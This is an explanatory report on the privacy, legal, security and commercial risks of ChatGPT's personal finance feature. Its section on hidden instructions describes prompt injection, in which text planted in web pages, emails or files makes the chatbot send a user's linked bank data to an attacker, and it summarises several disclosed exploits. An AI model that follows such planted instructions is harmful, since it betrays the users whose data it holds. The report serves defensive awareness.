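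OpenAI says that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, but the policy doesn't define "sensitive data", and state laws often define it narrowly. California's definition, for example, covers an account number combined with a password but not an ordinary restaurant bill. A payment to a fertility clinic is a harder case because it may reveal something about health. The May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) also said that the company doesn't "sell" personal data, though it may share limited data with marketing partners to promote its own products.

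OpenAI can change these terms by posting a new version. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policies automatically, recorded five changes between the start of May and September 2026. Most were small, but someone who read the policy only when Finances launched in May would have missed the later ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, so the 30-day deletion promise has some legal force. OpenAI hasn't promised to use bank data only for Finances, so the FTC can't easily hold it to that limit.

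### Court orders and lawsuits

A court can override the deletion terms. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted it as evidence in their copyright case. The order covered the chats of Free, Plus and Pro users, including chats they had deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

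Those orders came before Finances, so they could not have covered any synced bank data. But a similar order today could delay the deletion of a conversation that lists someone's transactions. The users would have no say, because they are not parties to the case.

Individual disputes may be a more common risk. In a divorce, a spouse's lawyer can already subpoena bank statements. If the other spouse has told ChatGPT that some of the payments were for a secret loan, the lawyer might try to obtain that conversation too. Conversations with a lawyer are usually privileged, but people can't count on the same protection for conversations with a chatbot. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 also limits how federal agencies can obtain customer records from a bank. It covers banks, credit unions, card issuers and similar lenders, so it probably doesn't protect the copy at OpenAI.

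#### The Google and Meta case

Other lawsuits claim that OpenAI itself shared conversations improperly. Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user in San Diego, sued on 13 May 2026, two days before OpenAI launched Finances. According to PPC Land (2026), she alleges that tracking code in ChatGPT sent users' queries and personal identifiers to Meta and Google in real time without the users' consent. She wants to represent everyone in the United States who has used ChatGPT.com. Her queries included sensitive information about her health and finances, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google*.

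Another Californian, Saje Lim, had filed a similar suit on 5 May. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) described it as one of the first of its kind in federal court. Lim withdrew the suit on the day Couture sued, according to the newsletter p4sc4l, so no judge ruled on its merits.

Couture's allegations are about what people type into the ChatGPT website. She doesn't claim that OpenAI sent Meta or Google the data it receives through Plaid. But a typed question, such as "How do I pay off $5,000 on my Chase card?", can contain the same information.

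OpenAI's main defence is consent. It asked the court to dismiss the case in July, and Couture rewrote her complaint before the judge ruled. The new version cites OpenAI's claim that 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). OpenAI asked again for a dismissal on 19 August, arguing that Couture had accepted policies which "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported. In OpenAI's view, those policies cover prompts on any subject, including health and budgeting.

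News coverage had reported no ruling on that motion by early December. A motion to dismiss mostly tests whether the claims are legally sound, so the court has not yet decided whether the transfers happened as Couture describes. In its launch announcement, OpenAI tells users that their financial data is sensitive and that they control it, but its argument in court relies on a general policy that applies to a question about debt as it does to any other.

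The claims in Lim's suit carry statutory damages of $5,000 per violation, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. One violation for each of a million people would come to $5 billion. But ChatGPT's terms include an arbitration agreement, which could keep many users' claims out of court if judges enforce it.

In September, two other users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The privacy policy does say that OpenAI monitors content and gives data to vendors that provide safety and support services. The dispute is over whether OpenAI misled users about how private their conversations are.

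### How US privacy law applies

The main federal law on financial privacy is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. It covers "financial institutions", which it defines by their activities, so a company doesn't need to be a bank to be covered. Processing financial data and giving financial advice can both qualify a company. Plaid fits the definition fairly easily because its main business is moving financial data.

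Whether the Act covers OpenAI is less clear, because the FTC's rules under it apply only to companies "significantly engaged" in financial activities. A user could argue that OpenAI meets this test, citing the dedicated Finances page, the links to bank accounts and the 200 million people who ask ChatGPT about money each month. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is a general chatbot and that finance is a small part of what it does.

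If the Act covers OpenAI, the company must explain its privacy practices, protect customer data with a security programme, and let customers opt out of some sharing with outside companies. The Act does not generally give people a right to have their data deleted. Regulators enforce it, and people can't sue under it.

The Act could restrict OpenAI even if it is not a financial institution. When a bank shares data under one of the Act's exceptions, such as a customer's instruction, the recipient may generally use the data only for the purpose behind that exception. It is debatable whether that purpose includes training a general AI model. OpenAI could argue that users agreed to training when they accepted its privacy policy and left the setting on. A critic could reply that someone who links a bank account to see their spending has asked only for help with budgeting. Couture's case involves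 a similar dispute over consent, but under different laws.

#### State laws and credit reports

Many state privacy laws go further in some ways by letting people see, correct and delete their data. OpenAI's *U.S. State Privacy Laws* (2026) lists 19 states whose laws require specific disclosures, including California, Texas and Virginia. New York and Florida are not on the list.

However, these laws usually exempt companies or data that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already covers. California exempts the data, while some other states exempt the whole company. If OpenAI counts as a financial institution, Californians gain federal protections for their synced data but may lose the state right to have it deleted, which would leave them relying on OpenAI's own 30-day deletion promise. If OpenAI doesn't count, the state right is more likely to apply. Plaid may also be able to refuse some deletion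 requests under these exemptions, even though its website accepts them.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs the Experian connection. Experian needs a legally permitted reason to release a credit report, and a person's written instruction is one. The form that users complete to link their report appears to serve as that instruction. The Act also gives people the right to dispute errors, but they must do so with Experian or the lender.

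Ordinary bank data in Finances probably falls outside that Act, because a credit report is information that someone uses, or expects to use, for decisions such as whether to grant a loan, not for setting a restaurant budget. Lawyers have long disagreed about data aggregators. Some say aggregators merely pass on data at the customer's request, while others say they act as credit bureaus by collecting and sorting it for lenders. Plaid has a separate company, Plaid Check, that produces credit reports for lenders under the Act.

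Whether the Act applies could matter more if OpenAI goes ahead with its plan to let users apply for credit cards in ChatGPT. If OpenAI gave a card company transaction data to help it decide whether to approve an applicant, the case for applying the Act would be much stronger than when ChatGPT only charts a user's spending.

### How Claude's terms differ

The clearest difference between ChatGPT's finance feature and Claude's is whether the company trains its models on users' conversations. Anthropic does not train on conversations in Claude's finance feature, according to *Anthropic adds personal finance feature to Claude* (Maxam, 2026). OpenAI may do so unless the user turns training off. Someone who does that before linking an account, and never rates an answer, gets roughly the same protection from OpenAI, so the difference matters most for people who never open the settings.

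The promise is also stricter than Anthropic's terms for ordinary chats. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified data for up to five years, according to the privacy company DeleteMe.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Training on finance chats | On by default, with an opt-out | No |
| Memory of finance chats | Saves financial memories for later | Designed not to save them |
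| Deleted chats | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Removed from back-end storage within 30 days |

The two companies have similar deletion terms for chats. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that a deleted conversation disappears from the user's history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days. Claude can read up to two years of transactions, according to Keverenge.

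According to Era, a company that sells its own way of connecting accounts to Claude, Anthropic designed Claude not to save anything to memory from a chat in which it has used someone's accounts, or to search that chat later. This leaves fewer copies of the user's explanations to find and delete, but the user may have to repeat background in the next chat.

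## What an attacker could gain from a linked account

A thief who takes over someone's ChatGPT account can't move money through the bank connection, because the access is read-only. But the thief can see the owner's balances, debts, spending and goals in one place. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a theft of bank data from Finances. OECD's *ChatGPT Launches Financial Management Feature, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents, listed the feature in May as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but none had been reported. Since then, researchers have twice found ways to take over ChatGPT accounts.

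### What read-only access leaves open

Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told The Record that view-only access is "meaningfully safer than an agent that can move money" but still not low-risk. Someone who took over an account could see its owner's investments, debts, spending and financial history together. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, was more worried about having so many people's finances on one platform, which makes it a valuable target because a single breach could reveal what its users own and how they spend.

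Both work for security vendors that benefit when people worry about such attacks. Noma sells tools for securing AI systems, and Acalvio sells decoys that detect intruders. Still, Kelley's description of what a thief would see largely matches OpenAI's description of what the dashboard shows the account's owner.

An intruder could also ask ChatGPT to list the largest balances and regular payments, which would take seconds instead of the hours needed to read through a year of bank statements. A linked credit report may include cards and loans from lenders the owner never connected through Plaid.

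The read-only limit doesn't cover the rest of ChatGPT. The ChatGPT Work agent asks for confirmation before making a payment, but a thief using a stolen account might be able to confirm it. ChatGPT's payment function requires biometric approval, which should be harder to get around.

### How stolen details help a fraudster

The data would probably be most useful for tricking the owner into transferring money, which an attacker couldn't do through ChatGPT. A caller who claims to be from the owner's bank is more convincing if they know roughly how much the owner has there and what the owner paid for car insurance last week. US law generally requires banks to refund transfers made by a thief, but gives much less protection to customers who were tricked into sending the money themselves.

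Such fraud is already common. The Federal Trade Commission received reports of $2.95 billion in losses to impersonation scams in 2024. The real total is probably higher, because many victims never report the crime. But the figure doesn't show how many of the scammers had their victims' financial details, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm a leak from Finances would do.

### Taking over a ChatGPT account

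The simplest way into the account is to use a password that the owner has reused elsewhere or typed into a fake login page. An attacker who controls the owner's email account or phone number may also be able to reset the login.

Flaws in ChatGPT can expose even careful users. On 25 July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI combined two critical flaws to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). With help from Anthropic's Claude, they reached OpenAI's code repositories within 72 hours of their first discovery, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). They reported the intrusion to OpenAI, which paid them a reward. Nothing indicates that they looked at anyone's bank data, but Plus and Pro subscribers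 could already link accounts.

The research group Parameter Labs found that a user could lose control of an account just by opening a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation. Code hidden in the conversation could copy the user's private chats and act in their name, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The group reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI rated it critical and fixed it by 26 October.

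The researchers tested the attack only on their own accounts, and there is no report that it exposed Finances data. But free users in the US had been able to link their banks since 2 October, and a private chat about spending may well list transactions. Two-factor authentication would not have helped, because the attack used a session the victim had already logged in to.

### A breach at OpenAI or a supplier

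Between November 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI disclosed three security incidents that began with outside companies or software. All three came before Finances launched, so none exposed its data.

On 9 November 2025, the analytics company Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied data from its systems, including some OpenAI customer details. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs, but did not include chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI at first said that the incident affected users of its API, the service for software developers. In December it clarified that the incident also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned that criminals could use the details for phishing. A list of someone's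 debts would be far more useful for phishing than a name and an email address.

The other two incidents involved software that OpenAI's developers use. Attackers compromised the code library Axios on 31 March 2026, but OpenAI found no evidence that they accessed user data, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026). In May, malware in another library, TanStack, infected two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from OpenAI's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days before the Finances launch, again reported no evidence of access to user data.

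The affected repositories also contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. A criminal with one of these certificates might be able to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine and use it to collect passwords. OpenAI found no sign of such misuse, replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update their apps.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI began rolling out protections that would have blocked the TanStack malware, but the two infected devices had not yet received them. This is a fairly ordinary lapse for a large company, but it suggests that someone linking a bank account shouldn't rely on OpenAI's defences always being complete.

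### A breach at Plaid

Plaid disclosed an incident shortly before the launch. Mobile carriers reassign old phone numbers to new customers, and in rare cases Plaid matched a number's new owner with the previous owner's account. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 294 affected people. The problem began on 25 December 2024, and Plaid finished identifying the people affected on 22 April 2026, almost 16 months later.

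In the letter to those people, which accompanied Plaid's *Notice Pursuant to N.H. Rev. Stat. § 359-C:20* (2026), Plaid warned that a stranger, or an app the stranger had connected, might have seen their:

- name, date of birth and address
- driver's licence or Social Security number
- bank name and account number.

That is more sensitive in some ways than what ChatGPT gets through Plaid, which doesn't include full account numbers. Bank passwords were not exposed.

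Plaid attributed this incident to a technical fault, with no attacker involved, although Cyber Daily's *US fintech firm OpenAI is using for linking bank accounts to ChatGPT* (2026) called it a "years-long cyber incident". A law firm was looking into a possible class action. The incident could not have involved Finances, because Plaid cut the affected connections before the feature launched.

The fault affected very few people for a company that serves more than 9,000 apps. The long delay is more worrying, because Finances is less than seven months old and a similar fault there might not have come to light yet.

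A hack of Plaid could be much more serious, especially for people whose bank passwords Plaid stores.

### Hidden instructions in web pages and files

An attacker may be able to steal financial data without getting into the account, by putting instructions in a web page, email or file that ChatGPT reads. ChatGPT may follow these instructions as if they came from the user. This is called prompt injection. The read-only limit offers little protection, because the attacker only needs ChatGPT to read private data and send it to the attacker.

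Researchers have shown several times that this can work:

- **September 2025:** The security company Radware described a flaw that could have let attackers take data from Gmail accounts linked to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. OpenAI fixed it on 3 September, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to Insurance Journal (2025).
- **April 2026:** Researchers disclosed that a malicious prompt could have sent out summaries of a user's messages and uploaded files. OpenAI had already fixed the problem, as Salmon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT flaw let hackers steal data via DNS queries*.
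- **September 2026:** Check Point Research got ChatGPT to pass data from a test victim's linked Gmail account to another ChatGPT account while it answered an ordinary question. OpenAI has closed that route, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

None of these demonstrations is known to have used Finances. But Check Point pointed out that the possible damage grows with every app a user connects, and a bank account is among the most sensitive. ChatGPT can use the linked data in ordinary conversations, including ones where it also reads web pages. OpenAI has fixed each known flaw but not the underlying weakness, which is that the model can treat an attacker's text as a request from the user.

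### Which steps help against which attack

Kelley recommends multi-factor authentication, logging out of other sessions, reviewing memory settings, turning off training for sensitive chats, and deleting chats and memories that are no longer needed. The table lists the kinds of attack that most of these steps and two others help against.

| Step | Account takeover | Breach at OpenAI | Breach at Plaid | Hidden instructions |
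|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Blocks most stolen passwords | No help | No help | No help |
| Logging out other sessions | Removes an intruder who is still logged in | No help | No help | No help |
| Deleting chats and memories | Leaves less to read | Leaves less to steal | No help | Leaves less to send |
| Connecting fewer accounts | Leaves less to read | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to send |
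| Lockdown Mode | Little help | No help | No help | Makes it harder to send data out |

A breach at a supplier such as Mixpanel is a separate case, because it exposes only what OpenAI has shared with that company.

Multi-factor authentication is the best first step because it takes a few minutes to set up and protects against the most common attack. Users who want more protection can turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces the password with a passkey or a physical security key. It also stops anyone from recovering the account by email or text message, according to OpenAI. But OpenAI's support staff can't restore access if the user loses all their keys.

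Logging out other sessions is useful after losing a phone or using a shared computer. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Rolling Out ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports that OpenAI has made Active Sessions, its feature for doing this, more widely available. If an intruder still has the password, the owner also needs to change it.

Lockdown Mode is OpenAI's main optional defence against hidden instructions. It launched for business customers on 13 February 2026 and began reaching personal accounts on 4 June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It makes stolen data harder to send out by limiting ChatGPT's connections to the web and other services, and it turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode. ChatGPT can still read malicious instructions in this mode, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* explains. Pulse 2.0's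 *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* lists Finances among the features that the mode handles separately, so users may want to check what still works before relying on the two together.

Connecting fewer accounts is the only step in the table that helps in every column. Someone who mainly wants to find forgotten subscriptions could link only the card they use for them, and not their savings or investment accounts. Deleting old chats also helps, though OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove them from its systems. Turning off training doesn't stop an intruder from reading the chat history.

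Parameter's researchers suggest opening shared conversations from unknown sources in a private browser tab without logging in. They also recommend checking for old shared links, since anyone with the link can read the conversation. A budget once shared with a partner may still be readable through its link.

### Compared with a budgeting app

A budgeting app that uses Plaid can hold the same balances and transactions as ChatGPT, so a thief who took over someone's budgeting account would learn much of the same information. A breach at Plaid could affect customers of both services. Plaid's phone number fault happened before ChatGPT had a finance feature.

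ChatGPT carries two main risks that a budgeting app without an AI assistant mostly lacks. A user's chats may explain their transactions, which could help a scammer or blackmailer. ChatGPT also reads web pages, files and emails from strangers, where attackers can hide instructions.

It is harder to say which company is more likely to suffer a breach. ChatGPT's huge user base makes it a bigger target, as Varadarajan argues, but also attracts more researchers who report flaws before criminals use them. Counting published flaws would therefore probably make ChatGPT look less secure than a small app that few people test.

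Someone who already uses a budgeting app and links the same accounts to ChatGPT has a second copy of their data and a second login to protect. Switching to ChatGPT and deleting the old app's data would avoid the duplication but still expose the user to the added risks of a chatbot.

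## Who pays when ChatGPT recommends a financial product

Lenders will pay to reach someone who owes $5,000 on a credit card at 27% interest and has never missed a payment. If that person links their accounts, ChatGPT may have both the balance and the interest rate. The borrower wants the cheapest way out of debt, but a company that earns commissions on new loans has a reason to recommend the loan with the highest commission.

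OpenAI earns money from Finances users through subscriptions and, on the Free and Go plans, through ads. Its announcements about Finances and its partnership with Intuit neither mention nor rule out a referral fee for financial products.

### Ways to earn money from a recommendation

| Method | Who pays OpenAI | Reason to favour one product | Does OpenAI use it for financial products? |
|---|---|---|---|
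| Subscription | The user | Almost none | Yes, on Go, Plus and Pro |
| Advertising | A company that wants users to see its ad | Some, if ads influence answers | Yes, on Free and Go |
| Referral fee | A lender, when a user applies or gets approved | Strong | Not disclosed |
| Partner placement | A company that wants its offers inside ChatGPT | Strong, if payment affects which offers appear | Partners have apps in ChatGPT, but any placement fees are undisclosed |

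A Plus subscriber pays $20 a month whichever credit card they choose, so subscriptions give OpenAI little reason to favour one lender. They do create a small conflict of interest when a user asks which subscriptions to cancel, because ChatGPT may be one of them.

Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's business. By 31 August, they were earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). That is about 5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts at $20 billion. But OpenAI had begun testing ads less than seven months earlier, so their share could grow quickly.

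### Ads in conversations about money

When OpenAI began testing ads in February, it promised to keep them away from "sensitive or regulated topics". In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about financial, medical and legal advice. The February announcement still contained the old promise in August, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

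OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allow financial companies in the US to advertise if OpenAI approves them case by case. Eligible products include credit cards, personal loans, mortgages, deposit accounts, insurance and brokerages. OpenAI bans ads for debt settlement and credit repair, which protects people in debt from some of the riskiest offers, but a lender could still advertise a loan for paying off credit cards.

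OpenAI also excludes conversations about "serious financial hardship" or unstable housing from advertising. Someone who asks for help because they can't pay their rent should therefore see no ads. It is less clear whether someone who pays every bill on time but owes $5,000 at 27% interest would see them. Under the policy, a passing mention of a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily exclude a conversation. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions.

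OpenAI isn't widely including ads in financial conversations but may show them when they fit the context, a spokesperson said, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. There is little public data on how often this happens. SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, tried 50,006 commercial prompts in the US in July and got an ad for about 26% of them, Search Engine Journal reported. The rate may be lower for ordinary questions about a household budget, since the test used shopping-style queries. About 14% of the ads were no more related to their own prompt than to a random one.

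In September OpenAI added a clause confirming its right to refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. Budgeting apps are allowed to advertise, but they compete with Finances, so OpenAI could refuse an ad for a rival app that would suit the user better.

### Whether linked accounts can influence ads

OpenAI still doesn't directly state on its current pages whether financial data could support advertising, a question Ridhi Shetty raised in May. Its ad policy doesn't mention linked accounts, and its help page for Finances doesn't mention ads.

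However, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a way bank data could influence ads. The ad system chooses ads based on the current conversation, including "personalized model responses" if the user has personalisation turned on. For example, a Free user with linked accounts might ask how much card interest they paid this year. ChatGPT looks up the transactions and answers $1,350. That answer is now part of the conversation, and an ad for a personal loan could appear below it.

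According to EconoTimes, the system finds such an ad by turning the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and looking for matches. A language model also selects candidate ads based on the chat. If several ads qualify, the system ranks them by factors including relevance and each advertiser's bid.

It is unclear whether the ad system can also use transactions that never come up in a chat, though OpenAI's privacy policy seems broad enough to allow it. It is also unclear whether financial memories influence ads. OpenAI describes them as "used specifically to inform financial conversations", which suggests they don't. But the ads page says personalised ads can draw on "past chats and memory" and makes no exception for financial ones.

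OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and not the conversation or the bank data. A user who clicks on an ad and applies for a loan will still give the lender a lot of information in the application.

Users who want to keep their finances out of ads have several options, each with a drawback:

- **Turning off personalisation** stops OpenAI from using past chats and memory for ads, but not the current conversation.
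- **Temporary chats** show no ads, but they can't use linked accounts.
- **The ad-free version of the Free plan** has lower message limits and lacks some tools.
- **Plus and Pro** have no ads but cost at least $20 a month.

The ad-free version isn't available on Go, so someone who pays $8 a month for Go may see ads that a Free user can turn off.

OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. They run on separate systems, and ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it. This should prevent a bank from paying for a favourable mention in an answer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights raises a different, hypothetical concern that a company could train a model to increase ad revenue, but it doesn't claim to have found OpenAI doing this.

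ChatGPT can give fair advice and still show an ad for a bad product below it. For example, it might correctly advise a user to pay off a credit card from savings, while the ad offers a loan with a large arrangement fee. The "sponsored" label shows that someone paid for the ad, but not whether the loan is a worse option than using savings.

### The plan with Intuit

Intuit owns the tax software TurboTax and Credit Karma, a service that shows people their credit scores and recommends cards and loans. OpenAI said in its launch announcement for Finances that it planned to use Intuit's services for tax and for credit card recommendations and applications. A user who asked about the tax on a sale of shares could get an estimate from Intuit and book a session with a local tax expert without leaving ChatGPT.

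Much of this now exists in separate apps. Intuit has opened its Credit Karma and TurboTax apps in ChatGPT to logged-in US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. In the Credit Karma app, people can shop for cards and loans that they are "more likely to be approved for". The TurboTax app estimates their tax refund and lets them book an expert. Intuit doesn't say that people can submit a card application without leaving ChatGPT, and it says the steps that follow its credit coaching take place in Credit Karma.

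The apps also aren't yet part of Finances, which connects only to Plaid and Experian. Intuit uses the data in a customer's own Intuit account, and says this data stays in its apps and doesn't train foundation models. Credit Karma's offers may therefore not be based on the transactions from a bank account the user has linked to ChatGPT.

OpenAI and Intuit have published only part of the financial terms of their partnership. Their November 2025 announcement included a new agreement that OpenAI (2025) valued at more than $100 million. The agreement covers Intuit's use of OpenAI's models in Intuit's products, so the money goes from Intuit to OpenAI. The announcement doesn't mention a payment for placing Intuit's apps in ChatGPT or a share of any commission.

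OpenAI therefore has a business reason to maintain a good relationship with Intuit, even if OpenAI earns nothing when a user takes out a card. Credit Karma has a more direct conflict of interest, because lenders pay it when its members take out their products. If ChatGPT sends a user to Credit Karma, the recommendation comes from a company that earns commissions, whether or not OpenAI gets a share.

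### Offers from Experian, Synchrony and Klarna

Other financial companies are bringing their products into ChatGPT. Experian started with personal loans and added credit cards on 27 August, according to PYMNTS's *AI Opens a New Distribution Channel for Credit* (2026). Experian is building a wider financial marketplace there, one type of product at a time.

Experian's credit cards arrived in ChatGPT on 27 August, and since 21 September Experian has also supplied credit reports and scores to Finances. A user could check their score there and then shop for a card in the marketplace. OpenAI's help page describes the credit report connection without mentioning the marketplace, so it is unclear whether Experian uses data from that connection to choose marketplace offers.

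Synchrony, a bank that issues store cards, plans to offer promotional financing, deals and rewards in ChatGPT. It also wants customers to be able to pay there with its Amazon, Walmart and Lowe's cards, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026). Klarna, best known for instalment payments, already has an app in ChatGPT that searches for products.

These offers bring credit closer to the moment of purchase. A person who asks Finances whether they can afford a $900 fridge may get sensible advice not to buy it this month, then find the same fridge through a shopping app with the cost spread over a year. The fridge would cost the same or more, but the monthly payment would make it look affordable. All three companies can benefit from this without influencing ChatGPT's budgeting advice.

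### What fees have done to rankings elsewhere

Comparison websites faced the same conflict long before chatbots did. In 2020 the FTC alleged that LendEDU, a site that compared student loans and other products, had called its rankings objective while selling higher positions to lenders. LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle.

Approval odds can mislead people as well. In 2022 the FTC accused Credit Karma of telling people they were "pre-approved" for cards and loans when they weren't. For many of those offers, lenders turned down almost a third of applicants. Credit Karma paid $3 million to settle. Much of this happened before Intuit bought the company in December 2020, but the case is a good reason to treat the odds in any such app as an estimate.

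Robo-advisers (automated investment services) have had a less visible version of the problem. Charles Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser but kept part of each customer's portfolio in cash, which earned money for Schwab's own bank. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Schwab hadn't properly disclosed this, and that Schwab's own data showed the cash would lower customers' returns in most market conditions. Schwab paid $187 million in 2022 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

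Regulators tend to pursue the worst examples, so these cases don't show how much fees distort a typical ranking. They do suggest that customers can't easily detect the problem themselves. The Schwab case is probably the closest to ChatGPT's position, because the customer saw a single recommended portfolio without alternatives. A chatbot also tends to give one answer, so a user who asks for a card recommendation can't tell which others it passed over.

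### Two cards and a useful disclosure

Suppose an app can recommend either of two cards to a user who spends $12,000 a year and carries a steady debt of $3,000. The figures are invented, and the example ignores interest on new purchases.

| | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on $3,000 for a year | $540 (18%) | $780 (26%) |
| Annual fee | $0 | $95 |
| Cash back on $12,000 | $120 (1%) | $240 (2%) |
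| **Yearly cost to the user** | **$420** | **$635** |
| Referral fee to the app | $50 | $250 |

Card A saves the user $215 a year, but Card B pays the app $200 more. The app could truthfully promote Card B by saying that it pays twice as much cash back.

Card B would be the right choice for some people. Someone who pays off the full balance every month pays no interest, so they would gain $145 a year from Card B and $120 from Card A. This makes a biased recommendation hard to spot, because whether it is wrong depends on the user's debts. An app with access to linked accounts could work out whether the user carries a balance, so a wrong recommendation would be harder to excuse.

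Showing approval odds wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose the app earns $50 for Card A and $250 for Card B, but only if the lender approves the application. If a user has an 80% chance of approval for Card A and a 40% chance for Card B, the app's expected earnings are $40 from Card A and $100 from Card B. It would still earn more by recommending Card B, even though that card costs the user more and the application is more likely to be rejected.

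A note saying "we may earn a commission" would be accurate for both cards and wouldn't help the user choose. A useful disclosure would have to include:

- the fee for each card, or at least which one pays more
- whether fees affected the choice or order of the cards
- which kinds of cards the app left out
- the yearly cost of each card, based on the user's own debts and spending.

The third item matters because the best card may come from a lender that pays no referral fees. A credit union might offer a card at 12% interest with no annual fee and no cash back. It would cost this user $360 a year, $60 less than Card A, but an app that lists only cards from lenders that pay for referrals would not show it.

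Until apps publish this information, users can ask ChatGPT to compare a recommended card with one from their own bank or credit union, using the interest rates and fees on each lender's website. They don't need to link an account for this. They can also ask whether anyone gets paid if they apply, but ChatGPT may not have the terms of a partner's deals.

### New York's inquiry

In the week before 7 December, New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, issued a formal request for information on how financial companies, AI developers and others use AI agents that deal with consumers. Its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, had raised the subject in a speech at the New York Federal Reserve on 26 June, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*.

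PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the regulators want to know who is paying when AI assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) lists four groups of questions in the request: uses, benefits and risks; data use and training; the actions agents take and the controls on them; and cybersecurity. Payment doesn't have its own group, but questions about fees could fall under the first, since a hidden commission is a risk to consumers.

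Asrow said the answers to the request would help the department set "clear expectations" and inform its future policy. The request isn't an accusation against OpenAI or any other company, and it doesn't create new rules. The department could also ask the lenders it licenses what they pay for referrals, which might reveal terms that the AI companies and their partners keep private. But this would miss many of the biggest card issuers, which are national banks supervised by federal agencies.

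## Whether US law treats ChatGPT as an investment adviser

By early December 2026, no US court or regulator had publicly ruled on whether Finances makes OpenAI an investment adviser. Under the main federal law, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, that probably depends on what a user asks. Help with budgets and card debt falls outside the Act, but a recommendation to sell a fund in the user's own account could well fall within it, despite OpenAI's disclaimer.

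The label matters because an investment adviser usually has to register with the SEC or a state, and owes its clients a fiduciary duty.

### The three parts of the test

Section 202(a)(11) of the Act defines an investment adviser as anyone who "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others" about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's guide, splits the definition into three parts: advice about securities, compensation and being in the business. SEC staff explained how they read each part in a 1987 release developed with the association of state securities regulators. They wrote it for financial planners and others who give investment advice as part of a wider service, which is roughly what OpenAI does.

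**Advice about securities.** Shares, bonds and investment funds are securities, but credit cards, savings accounts and mortgages are not, at least for the people who use them. According to a summary by the exam-preparation company Achievable, the staff consider that a general recommendation about how to divide money between types of investment can count, even if it doesn't name a particular share.

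| What ChatGPT might do in Finances | Is it advice about securities? |
|---|---|
| Set a monthly limit for restaurants | No |
| Say which card to pay off first | No |
| Suggest moving idle cash to a savings account | No |
| Suggest moving idle cash to a money market fund | Yes |
| Show how a portfolio is split, or today's price changes | Probably not, because it only gives information |
| Suggest moving a fifth of a portfolio from shares to bonds | Yes |

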